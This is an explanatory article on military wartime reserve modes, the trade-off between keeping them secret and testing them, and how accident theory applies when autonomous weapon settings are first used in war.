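# Wartime reserve modes and autonomous behavior never exercised in peacetime

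## What wartime reserve modes are, and other settings used only in war

A wartime reserve mode is a way of operating a sensor, weapon, radio or countermeasure that a military keeps unused until war or an emergency so that opponents cannot prepare for it. A radar may have frequencies on which its crew never transmits in peacetime. A jammer may have a technique, never transmitted outside a laboratory, for use against one particular missile. Other settings go unused for reasons besides secrecy. Navies leave automatic firing off in peacetime because it could shoot down an airliner, some trials are too expensive to run, and some equipment faces its hardest task only against a real enemy. The term *war settings* covers every mode, permission and piece of data that a system switches to in a crisis or war, whatever kept it unused before.

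Many systems with wartime settings can act without a person approving each action. Such a system may use those settings for the first time in a crisis, alongside other systems doing the same, when faults spread fastest and people have the least time to intervene.

### The official definition

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012), a manual of common doctrine for all the US services, defines wartime reserve modes (WARM) as characteristics or operating procedures of systems for sensing, communications, navigation, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. These modes are useful if "unknown to, or misunderstood by, opposing commanders before they are used", but an opponent who knew of them in advance could exploit or neutralize them. The manual adds that forces deliberately hold them back for war and that they are "seldom, if ever, applied or intercepted" before then.

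The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) replaced the 2012 manual. It keeps the definition's first sentence almost word for word but drops the sentence containing "seldom, if ever." Practice probably did not change, because the 2012 manual's glossary already lacked that sentence, and a mode that crews transmitted freely in peacetime would not stay unknown for long.

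The definition covers procedures as well as hardware and software, so a tactic can be a reserve mode. It concerns only what the opponent knows and leaves open how much the owner has tested. A mode could meet the definition after a thousand runs in a shielded chamber, or after none. The phrase "seldom, if ever, applied" is therefore good evidence that forces keep these modes off the air, but weak evidence about whether the modes work.

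Militaries keep secret which reserve modes exist today and which equipment has them. Doctrine confirms that militaries have such modes and withhold them, but it doesn't give the number of modes, their test records or their failure rates. Public evidence about how the modes would behave is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from old devices that are no longer secret, investigations of combat accidents, experiments on similar recognition software and the general theory of testing.

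### Radar, warning receiver and jammer

American doctrine divides electronic warfare into attack (jamming and other uses of energy against an enemy), support (finding and identifying other people's transmissions) and protection (keeping one's own equipment working despite interference). Both manuals list reserve modes under protection, with measures such as hopping between radio frequencies, though the definition clearly covers jammers and weapons too.

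A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometers a second, so an echo that returns after a time *t* comes from a range *R* = *ct*/2, where *c* is that speed. A delay of one millisecond means a target 150 kilometers away. The direction of the beam gives the bearing, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed of approach. An outsider can also record the pulses' frequency, their length and inner shape (the waveform), the interval between them and the rhythm with which the beam sweeps past.

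A warning receiver, carried by the aircraft or ship that a radar is looking for, listens for the radar's pulses and transmits nothing. The pulses travel only one way to reach it, so they are far stronger than the echo that returns to the radar, and the receiver can usually detect the radar before the radar detects the aircraft or ship. The receiver measures the pulses and compares them with its threat library, the stored descriptions of known emitters and targets. A match identifies the radar, for instance as the guidance radar of a certain missile, and its level of danger.

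The jammer can act on that name by drowning out the radar's echoes with noise, or by storing the incoming pulse and sending back an altered copy. Many modern deception systems use digital memories to make such copies, according to the *EW Glossary of Terms* from the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electronic warfare. A copy delayed by 100 microseconds produces a false target 15 kilometers behind the real one. To create a false target in front of itself, the jammer has to predict the radar's timing and transmit before the real pulse arrives. The radar's crew can respond by changing frequency, or by transmitting enough power that the true echo stands out above the jamming.

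Each of these devices can have something in reserve. For the radar, this may be a frequency band, a waveform, an unpredictable pulse interval, or a processing step that rejects delayed copies of the signal. For the jammer, it is mostly techniques and the knowledge of which technique works on which radar. The warning receiver emits nothing that an opponent could intercept, but it has secrets in its library and in its rules for sorting overlapping signals. A library entry for a radar reveals that somebody managed to record that radar. Tactics can also be kept in reserve, such as when a group of ships goes silent or which of them transmits while the others listen.

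One side's reserve mode is designed to be missing from the other side's threat library. A receiver that encounters such a mode may report an unknown signal, misidentify it or report nothing. An F-35 fighter has already failed to identify a Russian radar.

### Why a setting goes unexercised

In the strict sense of the official definition, a setting is a wartime reserve mode only if it is held back in peacetime to keep it secret. An adversary can learn about a mode by listening or by electronic probing, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as radiating at another side's equipment to learn its functions and capabilities. Even a short trial in the open can therefore reveal a mode.

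Other settings are not secret but stay off in peacetime because they are dangerous to use. Some warships, for example, are widely known to be able to fire automatically, but doing so near an air route would put passing aircraft at risk. Transmitting can also do harm, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list separate radiation hazards to people, ordnance and fuel. Legally, a transmission inside a foreign country needs that country's consent, and American forces may never deliberately jam certain frequencies, such as those for international distress calls.

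Cost also limits live testing. A live trial of a defense against forty missiles needs about forty targets, a large stock of interceptors and a cleared stretch of sea, and a single trial provides little evidence. The Association of Old Crows lists avoiding "costly live testing" as a main use of simulation in this field. A navy that tries a setting once against two targets has exercised it in a sense, but not at the scale for which it bought the system.

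Some settings go unused in peacetime because the conditions that call for them don't arise. No rule forbids a navy from tracking hundreds of objects through heavy jamming from both sides with half its data links down, but this doesn't happen in peacetime. Even a well-funded exercise can't fully recreate those conditions, because the enemy creates half of them and has reserve modes too. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, equipment is more likely to have safety, interoperability and reliability problems in an electromagnetic environment other than the one it was designed and tested for.

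A setting often goes untested in peacetime for several reasons at once, and each calls for a different remedy. Engineers can test a secret mode in a shielded room and a dangerous one with the launcher disconnected. An expensive trial needs a larger budget. When a setting is meant for conditions that do not arise in peacetime, engineers have to guess what those conditions will be, and they may be wrong.

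### Already installed, or loaded in the crisis

It also matters where a setting is kept in peacetime. Some war settings are already aboard. The code for a reserve waveform, for example, sits in the radar's memory, inactive until someone enters a command or a key. Engineers can test that exact code beforehand, at least in private. But programmers keep changing the software around it, so unless someone retests the dormant code after every update, the last test will have been run on an older version of the system.

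Other settings arrive only after the crisis has begun. The usual route is reprogramming, which means changing a system's threat library or software settings after new signals or threats come to light. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work into four phases:

1. Analysts collect signals, flag those that do not fit the existing descriptions, and check whether an odd signal is a real new capability, a probable malfunction of the enemy's set or a flaw in the collection.
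2. The service that owns the affected equipment judges how badly the change hurts it and chooses between new tactics, new software and new hardware. Tactics usually get the first look, because the other two take time.
3. Support centers write the change and verify it by simulation, on a test bench or on a range.
4. Units install it, or brief their crews on it.

So a late load gets some testing before it reaches a ship, and the same manual has commands practice the procedure in all major training events. But no peacetime exercise can include a library that nobody has written yet.

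A crisis load can also remove entries from the threat library. Tailoring a library to one region usually reduces the number of threats in memory, which shortens processing time and leaves fewer ambiguous labels on the operator's display. But the receiver will presumably have no entry for a system that appears where nobody expected it.

In a recognition system, a change of data can matter as much as a change of code. An edited library entry can make the system identify a fishing boat's radar as a missile's guidance radar, with no change to the software, and whatever acts on that label will then act differently.

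### One frigate, before and after

An invented frigate, the *Alder*, is on routine patrol in a busy strait when its captain receives the order at 06:00 to go to war settings. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, peacetime spectrum work is largely about securing access and avoiding interference, but as a crisis moves toward armed conflict, the aim becomes superiority over the enemy. On the *Alder*, this shift means six changes.

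| Setting | Routine patrol | First hour of war | Why unexercised | Where it was in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar | Usual band and pulse pattern | Reserve frequencies, irregular pulse timing | Secret | Installed, inactive |
| Jammer | Silent | Transmits automatically against any matched threat | Unsafe near civil traffic; some techniques secret | Installed, some data loaded late |
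| Threat library | Broad regional set | Shorter set, revised for this opponent | The new signals had not appeared | Not aboard; loaded at 06:25 |
| Identification rule | Crew queries unknown aircraft | Unknown aircraft closing fast count as hostile | Unsafe | Installed, with new limits typed in |
| Missile launch | An officer approves each shot | Automatic against tracks that meet preset rules | Unsafe | Installed, inactive |
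| Shared tracks | A few dozen, mostly from own sensors | Hundreds from several ships, many of them false | Too costly to stage | Installed, never run at this load |

If each setting has just two states, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In years of patrol, the crew has used only one. In the first hour of war they switch to another, in which all six settings are different. If they change the settings one at a time, the ship passes through five more combinations on the way. The *Alder*'s builders may have tested each setting in the table without ever testing all six wartime settings together.

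Forces under attack can also abandon their peacetime habits. Joint forces keep a list of restricted frequencies to stop their jammers from disrupting traffic that matters to them, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rank the self-protection of friendly forces above all these restrictions. If a missile is approaching, the *Alder* may jam on frequencies its crew avoided in every exercise.

### Autonomy, complexity, coupling and shared causes

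An autonomous system, once activated, selects and carries out some actions without a person approving each one. It need not learn or reason; a jammer that matches a signal to its library and then transmits qualifies. How autonomous a system is depends heavily on its settings. On patrol, the *Alder*'s missile system proposes a shot and an officer approves it. An hour later, with different settings, the same software launches by itself at any track that meets the rules, as the Aegis air defense system on American warships can when its crew allows it. People still make a decision in the second case, but they make it earlier, by approving a rule before anyone knows which aircraft or missiles it will apply to.

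A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Suppose a second frigate sails with the *Alder*, and the team that wrote the crisis library never saw a description of the second frigate's reserve radar mode because it was secret. The second frigate switches the mode on. The *Alder*'s receiver has no friendly entry for the signal and matches it to the nearest hostile one, so its jammer starts jamming an ally. The jammed ship loses track of its own helicopter, which now appears in the shared picture as an unknown aircraft approaching fast. The radar, library, jammer and identification rule have each worked to specification, but the two ships are close to fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. This chain of events is invented, but it starts with an ordinary problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff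 conceded in 2012 that commanders cannot always prevent their own side's electronic warfare from degrading friendly systems.

In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to notice and correct a fault. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 meters a second, first detected 25 kilometers away, arrives in 83 seconds. At 900 meters a second, it arrives in 28. Automatic firing exists because warning times are this short. Removing the pause for approval gives the defense the time it needs, but it also removes an officer's chance to notice that the track is a helicopter. A system can also be complex without being tightly coupled. A supply office may have many unforeseen interactions and still recover from them, because its clerks have days to sort things out.

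In a common-mode failure, one cause makes many supposedly separate units or safeguards fail together. Suppose each of three ships has a one in ten chance of misidentifying a certain signal. If the errors are independent, all three ships misidentify it one time in a thousand. If all three loaded the same library and the error is in the library, they all misidentify it one time in ten, and their agreement will look like confirmation to the crews. War settings are especially vulnerable to this because forces distribute them centrally and switch to them on the same order, so a fault that peacetime use never exposed can reach a whole fleet within the hour.

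## Why militaries withhold modes: the value of surprise and the cost of testing

The first use of a reserve mode is usually the most effective, but it also lets the opponent record the mode and study it. A military therefore has to decide which occasion justifies using the mode, and whether it can risk testing it beforehand.

### Waiting for a more important occasion

Spies and broken codes raise the same problem. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) analyzes them together with double agents, new weapons and sudden changes in standard operating procedures. Using any of these to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing how the surprise was achieved. The owner knows how much is at stake today but has to guess whether something more important will come up later.

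Axelrod used a dice game as an illustration. The published values fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll and collect $3 for each spot showing. Always taking the first roll makes $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or better, which makes $8.25. Waiting for a five or better makes only $6, and waiting for a six loses $3, because it takes six rolls on average ($21) to win $18.

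Axelrod showed that the best policy for problems of this kind is to set a threshold of importance and act on the first occasion that reaches it. In a broader class of models, where present conditions can affect the odds of what comes next, the best policy may not be a simple threshold. This limits how well the result applies to crises, since a small incident today can make a large one more likely tomorrow.

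Suppose a foreign drone shadows the frigate *Alder* in peacetime, and the crew could blind it with a reserve jamming technique. Doing so would give them a few hours of privacy, but the drone's owner could record the technique and adjust its missiles to resist it. The captain should probably put up with the drone, because the *Alder* may otherwise be unable to stop those missiles in a war.

The argument doesn't always favor waiting. A secret may face a steady risk of exposure every year, whether or not anything important happens. Important events are far apart in a long peace, so the secret can lose much of its value between them. Axelrod noted that an owner who expects such a peace has an incentive to exploit the secret early, for instance to influence the other side's defense spending.

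### Stealth, persistence and decay

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the argument to software vulnerabilities and distinguished two ways of losing a secret. A resource's *stealth*, *S*, is the probability that it will still be usable in the next period (say a year) if its owner uses it now. Its *persistence*, *P*, is the probability that it will still be usable then if the owner doesn't use it now. Both probabilities depend on the target as well as the resource, because a vigilant opponent notices more and makes repairs sooner.

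Let *s* be the stakes today and *T* the threshold at which the owner acts. *G*(*T*) is the average gain on the occasions when the owner does act, and *w* is a discount for delay, about 0.9 a year. The value of the resource, *V*, is then

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

The first half covers years when the stakes are high enough. The owner collects the gain and keeps the resource with probability *S*. The second half covers the other years, when the owner collects nothing and keeps it with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

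*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

The owner should therefore act when *s* is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, which means that today's gain must at least equal the future value that using the resource is expected to destroy.

Axelrod and Iliev modeled a case in which a die roll sets each year's stakes and stealth is half of persistence. With persistence at 0.1, the owner should act whatever the roll, since the resource will probably be gone by next year anyway. At 0.9, the best threshold (the lowest roll on which to act) is three, and at 1.0 it is four. With persistence fixed at 0.8, however, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from three to one, because a resource that survives being used can be used often.

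The best threshold also depends on the spread of the stakes. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, with persistence at 0.9 and stealth at 0.45, the formula puts the best threshold at the fifth face rather than the third, which means the owner should let two-thirds of all occasions go by.

Waiting to use a capability makes sense when its stealth is low, its persistence is high and a few rare events matter far more than the rest. Wartime reserve modes seem to fit all three conditions fairly well. Their stealth is low because opponents routinely record unfamiliar signals, and their persistence is high because a mode that never leaves the laboratory gives an opponent few chances to find it. A major war also matters vastly more than an incident on patrol.

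The case that Axelrod and Iliev criticized as premature was a nonmilitary one, China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010. China then controlled 97% of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics makers need, and it cut them off during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so the threat could not work the same way again. In a fairly minor dispute, China had used up leverage that might have lasted for years.

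Persistence, the chance that an unused mode will still work later, is the hardest number to estimate for a reserve mode. As a benchmark for software, Axelrod and Iliev cited a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the vulnerabilities in two web browsers over three years. Nobody has published a comparable figure for radar waveforms. A mode can lose its value without being transmitted, because a spy may sell it or the opponent may replace the radar it was meant to defeat, perhaps without knowing that the mode existed. An owner who hears that the radar will be replaced has a reason to use the mode sooner or stop paying for its upkeep.

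A University of Kent blog post objected that users of the 2014 model have to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. The objection is fair, and it applies at least as strongly to reserve modes. The formula can still show which way the threshold should move when one of the quantities changes, but not what the threshold is.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

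A military that withholds a mode from use must separately decide whether to let the opponent know about it. Green and Long (2020) examined that question for long peacetime rivalries in *Conceal or Reveal?*. They focused on what they called clandestine capabilities, whose military value drops sharply once the opponent takes countermeasures, usually because they exploit a weakness that the opponent can repair. While a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, a jamming technique that exploits a flaw in one missile's seeker may be worth nothing once the seeker's designers fix the flaw.

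Most earlier scholars held that states have few reasons to reveal clandestine military capabilities. Green and Long argued that revealing them in peacetime sometimes pays off, because a capability can't impress opponents or change their plans if they don't know about it. The decision depends partly on how unique the capability is, meaning whether the owner has other ways to do the same job, and on how well the opponent can respond. Long explained the extremes in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode. If a capability is unique and the opponent can easily fix the weakness it exploits, the owner should guard it most closely. If the owner has substitutes and the fix would take the opponent years, the owner loses little by revealing it. The other two combinations are harder to judge.

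In the 1960s, the United States kept its ability to track Soviet missile submarines secret because it gave a warning of war that the country could hardly get any other way, and because American officials thought the Soviet navy could counter it fairly easily. The spy John Walker and accomplices in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviet navy built longer-range missiles and moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of the capability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

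The closest example to a reserve mode is CANOPY WING, an American electronic warfare program of the early 1980s, known from East German intelligence sources. It was meant to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, called concealment the obvious choice because the Soviet Union could apparently have repaired the weaknesses easily. Most reserve modes can probably also be countered once an opponent has studied them, since a mode that could not be would hardly need to be held in reserve.

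In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog criticized the 2020 article and raised a further risk, that technology spreads. Green and Long replied in the same exchange. An opponent who learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it, and may pass it on to others. Uniqueness and ease of repair don't fully cover this risk. A capability might be safe to reveal by both tests, because the owner has substitutes and the opponent can't quickly protect itself, but still be harmful to reveal because the opponent could copy it. Britain's worry about Window, foil strips that confused radar, was partly that its opponent would copy it. One could defend the original framework by counting copying as another way for the opponent to respond, but "responsiveness" would then cover two things with different time scales and remedies.

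*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) says that militaries hide capabilities that an opponent could counter quickly or cheaply, as well as breakthroughs that they don't want others to imitate. It also considers how quickly the owner can take the next step in the competition. Losing one jamming technique does far less harm to a navy with five more ready than to one that needed ten years to develop its only technique.

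The F-117, an American attack aircraft designed to be hard to see on radar, illustrates the threshold for revealing a secret weapon. Mahnken recounts that the US Air Force declared it operational in October 1983 but did not unveil it until November 1988. The Air Force nearly used it in the 1986 strike on Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed. Its first extensive use came in the 1991 Gulf War, where it was central to the air campaign. Keeping its design secret was valuable even though its existence leaked early. The Soviets could read about American stealth research in the press from 1975, yet ten years later US intelligence still expected Soviet air defenses to remain vulnerable for at least another decade.

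### Adding tests to the calculation

All these arguments assume that the mode works. In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, *G*(*T*) is the gain from using the resource, a single term that can obscure many complications. They acknowledged this in the case of Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm unexpectedly escaped from its target, and its makers may not have properly weighed the consequences of an escape.

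A threshold policy makes this assumption more dangerous, because the stronger the reasons for withholding a mode, the more likely its first full run will come during the most serious event its owner ever faces.

Secrecy also interferes with practice. Reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) objected that a weapon kept completely hidden is prone to underperform because its users never practice under realistic conditions. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French army developed in such secrecy in the 1860s that it had little opportunity to work out how to use it. The gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Secrecy hampers planning too. In classified war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programs. One American wargamer told Green and Long that these programs appear as "magic pixie dust",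 with players asked to trust that they exist and will perform.

Testing is the obvious remedy, though Mahnken points out that an opponent can get more chances to collect information once a system reaches testing. The 2014 formula has no term for this. The following extension adds one, but the extension and all its numbers are illustrative.

To learn about a mode from a realistic open-air trial, an opponent has to record the signal, recognize it as new and work out what it is for. If the chances of these steps are, say, 20%, 25% and 40%, each trial has a 2% chance of giving the mode away. If the trials are independent, the chance that the mode stays secret through 30 of them is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Even a modest test program of that size therefore has about a 45% chance of exposing the mode.

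Independence is a strong assumption. If the danger comes from one listening ship that stays offshore for a week, the ship may record every trial that week and none in other weeks. With the same average risk per trial, the chance that the mode stays secret through all 30 trials is then higher than 55%, and it reaches 98% in the extreme case where the opponent detects either every trial or none. A navy that can tell when someone is listening can improve its chances further by testing on other days.

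Tests also have a benefit, which needs its own assumptions. Say the mode starts with a 40% chance of containing one serious fault. If the fault is there, each trial has a 20% chance of exposing it, and engineers then repair it perfectly. Say too that an intercepted mode becomes worthless. After *n* trials at a 2% risk, the chance of having a mode that is both secret and working is

(1 − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ) × 0.98ⁿ

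With no trials this is 60%. It rises to a peak of about 80% at seven trials and then falls. After 30 trials it is about 55%, so the owner would have been slightly better off not testing. By then the fault is almost certainly gone, but there is a nearly 50% chance that the mode is no longer secret.

| Chance that one trial gives the mode away | Secret survives 30 trials | Best number of trials | Chance that the mode is secret and works at that number |
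|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1 | 61% |
| 2% | 55% | 7 | 80% |
| 0.2% | 94% | 17 | 96% |

These numbers are for a faulty mode that is useless but harmless. An automatic launcher with a bad identification rule, however, may shoot down a friendly aircraft. If a faulty mode does as much harm as a working, secret one does good, the best number of trials at a 2% risk rises from seven to ten. The case for testing in the open is therefore stronger for settings that act on their own than for something like a reserve radio frequency, where a failure mostly means lost communication.

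The model leaves out how many trials an owner would need to be confident that the mode is reliable, which is usually far more than seven. It also assumes a single fault, but real software has many, and some appear only when other wartime settings are switched on.

### What changes the trade

The table suggests that reducing the risk per trial helps more than finding the ideal number of trials. Shielded test chambers bring the risk close to zero but make tests less realistic. Remote ranges and careful timing also reduce it. From 1977 the Air Force flew HAVE BLUE, the forerunner of the F-117, against a variety of radars, including Soviet equipment. TACIT BLUE, another secret stealth aircraft, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, and according to Mahnken the government did not acknowledge it until 1996. So an aircraft can be tested extensively and still kept secret. But these aircraft were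 easier to test in secret than a radar or jammer, because they were designed to return as little signal as possible, whereas testing a radar mode in the open requires transmitting it.

The faster an enemy can reprogram, the more certain a leak is to do harm, but the less the secret is worth. An opponent that needs two years to turn a recording into a countermeasure gains little from a trial it intercepts a month before a war, so the owner of the mode can test it freely as war approaches. An opponent that can update its threat libraries overnight can exploit any trial, however late, but it would also counter an untested mode within a day or so of fighting. Against that opponent, the owner might reasonably hold a larger stock of cheaper modes and worry less about any one of them.

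Some modes lose their value after a single use, whatever the owner does. In the 2014 model, their stealth is close to zero. A leak during a trial would destroy that value, which is an argument for keeping such a mode off the air. But a failure in combat would destroy it too, because the opponent will have seen the mode before engineers can correct it. Engineers can repair a reusable mode after a bad first day, so single-use modes need the most testing, in places where nobody can listen. If private tests can't reproduce the conditions that matter, a few open trials may still be worth the risk. The opponent will learn the mode on its first day of use anyway, so the owner is risking one day's advantage, which could be large or small depending on when the mode is used.

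The owner may also never find out that an enemy has discovered its secret. After the Walker ring exposed American submarine tracking, the United States took a while to work out what had happened, as Long told International Security. A fleet in that position could go to war relying on a mode that had excellent test records but that the enemy had countered years before.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether militaries strike a sensible balance. Mahnken writes that security offices exist to conceal, operational commanders want both secrecy and training, and only the most senior officials are in a position to weigh one against the other. Mahnken also expects decision-makers to give more weight to the risks of disclosure than to its hypothetical benefits. The same bias probably affects testing, because if an adversary intercepts a trial, someone has to answer for it within months, while an undetected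 fault comes to light only in a war that may never happen.

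## Accident theory and systems that first run fully in war

An undetected fault in a reserve mode may only make the mode useless. Several small faults, each harmless alone, are more dangerous if they combine when a whole fleet runs on settings it has never used. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether careful organizations can prevent such accidents, and computer scientists had a similar argument over missile defense.

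### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre retold Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and applied the theory to weapons.

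At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed on their water line, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that showed it was closed. The reactor shut itself down, but the core stayed hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve then opened and stuck open. Its indicator light failed, and a third of the water in the core escaped. The failures began within 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

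Each of these faults was simple and preventable. But nobody could have listed in advance all the ways a plant's ordinary faults might combine. In a tightly coupled system, an accident is therefore inevitable over a long enough period, and engineers can't reliably estimate how often to expect one because they haven't thought of the combinations that will cause it.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, which Ding (2024) summarizes in *Machine Failing*. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because a small mishap can spread quickly, but complex systems need decisions made by local people who understand the equipment. An organization whose system is both tightly coupled and complex will have trouble meeting either need.

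An accident that is inevitable over a long enough period can still be unlikely in a short war. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in each hour of running. Over 20 years of continuous use, its owner should expect 17 or 18 accidents, but in a three-day war the chance of an accident is only 0.7%. War settings are more worrying because their first hours of use are probably much more dangerous than later ones, when people have found and repaired the worst faults. If the chance is 1 in 100 per hour over the same three days, the chance of at least one accident is about 51%. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for war settings.

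### Switching a fleet to war settings

The frigate *Alder* tests its patrol settings every day it is on patrol. If they contain a fault that appears about once a month, the crew will probably report it within the year and someone will repair it. The same fault in the automatic launch code, which is unused in peacetime, could go unnoticed for fifteen years, just as the closed valve at Three Mile Island caused no trouble until the plant needed emergency water. Switching to war settings activates all the unused code at once, when a failure would do the most harm.

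It also creates new combinations. Six settings change on the *Alder*, which makes 15 pairs of settings that have never run together at sea. If ten such ships switch over, there are 60 changed settings and 1,770 pairs, of which 1,620 join settings on different ships. Most of these pairs won't affect each other, and identical ships repeat the same pairs, so the number of real hazards is far smaller. But a shipbuilder who tests every pair on one ship still covers less than a tenth of the total. The ships also exchange data, so a false track that jamming produces on one ship's radar may reach another ship's launcher looking like any other track.

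At the same time, people have fewer chances to intervene. Scharre measures this danger by damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. A launcher that needs approval for each shot can fire only one mistaken shot before an officer has another chance to stop it. Suppose the *Alder*'s launcher can fire every five seconds on automatic, and an officer needs 40 seconds to realize that its targets are friendly and shut it down. It would fire eight missiles in that time, and finding a problem can take far longer than 40 seconds, as it did for the operators at Three Mile Island.

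Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee safety, because a crew that trusts its equipment may approve whatever the equipment proposes, as an American Patriot missile crew did in 2003 when it shot down a British aircraft. Approval is more useful if the officer has an independent source of information, such as a radio call to the aircraft, and time to use it.

Scharre's most extreme case is mass fratricide, in which autonomous weapons of the same type all keep attacking the wrong targets until they run out of ammunition. A faulty threat library loaded on every ship could cause this.

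Safeguards of different kinds can also fail together. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had protection against earthquakes, power cuts and floods. In 2011 an earthquake cut its power from the grid and caused a tsunami that came over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators. An order to switch to war settings could cause a similar common-mode failure. On every ship it removes the approval step, replaces the threat library and changes the radar's behavior, so the safeguards weaken just as the equipment becomes less familiar. A commander could reduce this danger by switching a few ships first and watching them for an hour, but there may not be time for that during an attack.

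Perrow's conflict over authority would then arise within the fleet. The *Alder*'s captain may see that the new library is wrong but can't correct it on the other nine ships. The fleet commander can order all ten to switch back but may not know which of a dozen odd reports matters.

### When both sides' hidden modes meet

Even if the whole fleet could rehearse in private, it could not rehearse against the enemy's actual reserve modes. If one side has ten of these modes and the other has twelve, there are 120 possible pairings, and neither side can list them because each knows only its own modes. A navy can test its modes against its best guesses about the enemy's, but it is most likely to guess wrong about the modes the enemy has hidden best.

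Suppose the *Alder* switches its radar to irregular pulses. An enemy ship's receiver doesn't recognize the signal, so its jammer automatically responds with a technique that its crew has never transmitted. The *Alder*'s software doesn't recognize that technique either and classifies the distorted echoes as incoming missiles, and the launcher fires at them. The enemy ship detects real launches and fires back. Both ships' systems have worked as programmed, and neither captain has decided to start an exchange of fire.

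This chain of events is hypothetical, and there is no public record of one like it. The two modes could just as easily have no effect on each other. If something goes wrong, however, it will be unusually hard to stop, because nobody can see both halves of a system made up of two hostile fleets or order both fleets to stop. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, one company ran the plant, and its staff could inspect every valve once they knew where to look.

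An opponent may also try to cause failures on purpose. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and manipulation of a system's behavior. A secret mode has some protection against spoofing and manipulation at first, because an opponent can't exploit reactions it has never observed. But secrecy also makes accidental interactions harder to foresee.

### Can constant practice prevent such accidents?

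Perrow's critics pointed to organizations that run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They and later researchers called such organizations *high-reliability organizations*.

According to Ding's summary of this research, such organizations defer to expertise, work hard to learn from failures, and centralize or decentralize authority as the situation demands. Experienced front-line operators can sometimes bypass bureaucratic procedures to keep a system safe. If authority can shift this way, Perrow's conflict between central and local control is less serious than it seemed. Researchers have found similar strengths in the US submarine force, and some scholars recommend this kind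 of organization for managing autonomous weapons.

A carrier's crew becomes skilled by repeating almost the same task thousands of times, and the task changes fairly little in war. When nobody has practiced with a setting, the crew has no experienced operator to defer to and no small failures to learn from. Authority can pass to the right person only if someone has time to notice the problem, but automatic settings exist because time is short. The crew may not even know that a secret mode exists until they receive the order to use it.

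A crew that regularly reports odd readings, questions the computer's labels and practices switching back to manual control will probably still handle a strange mode better than one that doesn't. Crews can also train on simulators, but a simulator reproduces the mode as its designers understand it, so it is least useful for finding what they overlooked. High-reliability theory is therefore more promising for settings that stay off because they are dangerous or expensive, since crews can practice much of the work with the launcher disconnected, than for secret modes or conditions that only an enemy can create.

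Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which their owners also never use for their main purpose. He found a long series of close calls and concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. Supporters of high-reliability theory can point out that none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear war. Practice on live equipment also has its own dangers. In a 1979 false alarm, Ding writes, data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that wasn't happening.

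### Ding's alternative: faults from the design stage

Ding argued that both theories concentrate on how military organizations use software and give too little attention to its earlier development. Contractors write most of that software, and many of the decisions that affect safety are made years before military personnel use it. One study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

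Ding blamed the "waterfall" method of development, in which a contractor works through requirements, design, programming, testing and deployment in a fixed order. Operators mostly get to comment near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. This can lead to accidents because the displays and controls may be confusing, the developers may never learn how crews will use the system, and testers may find faults too late for a redesign. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could change its settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money on it.

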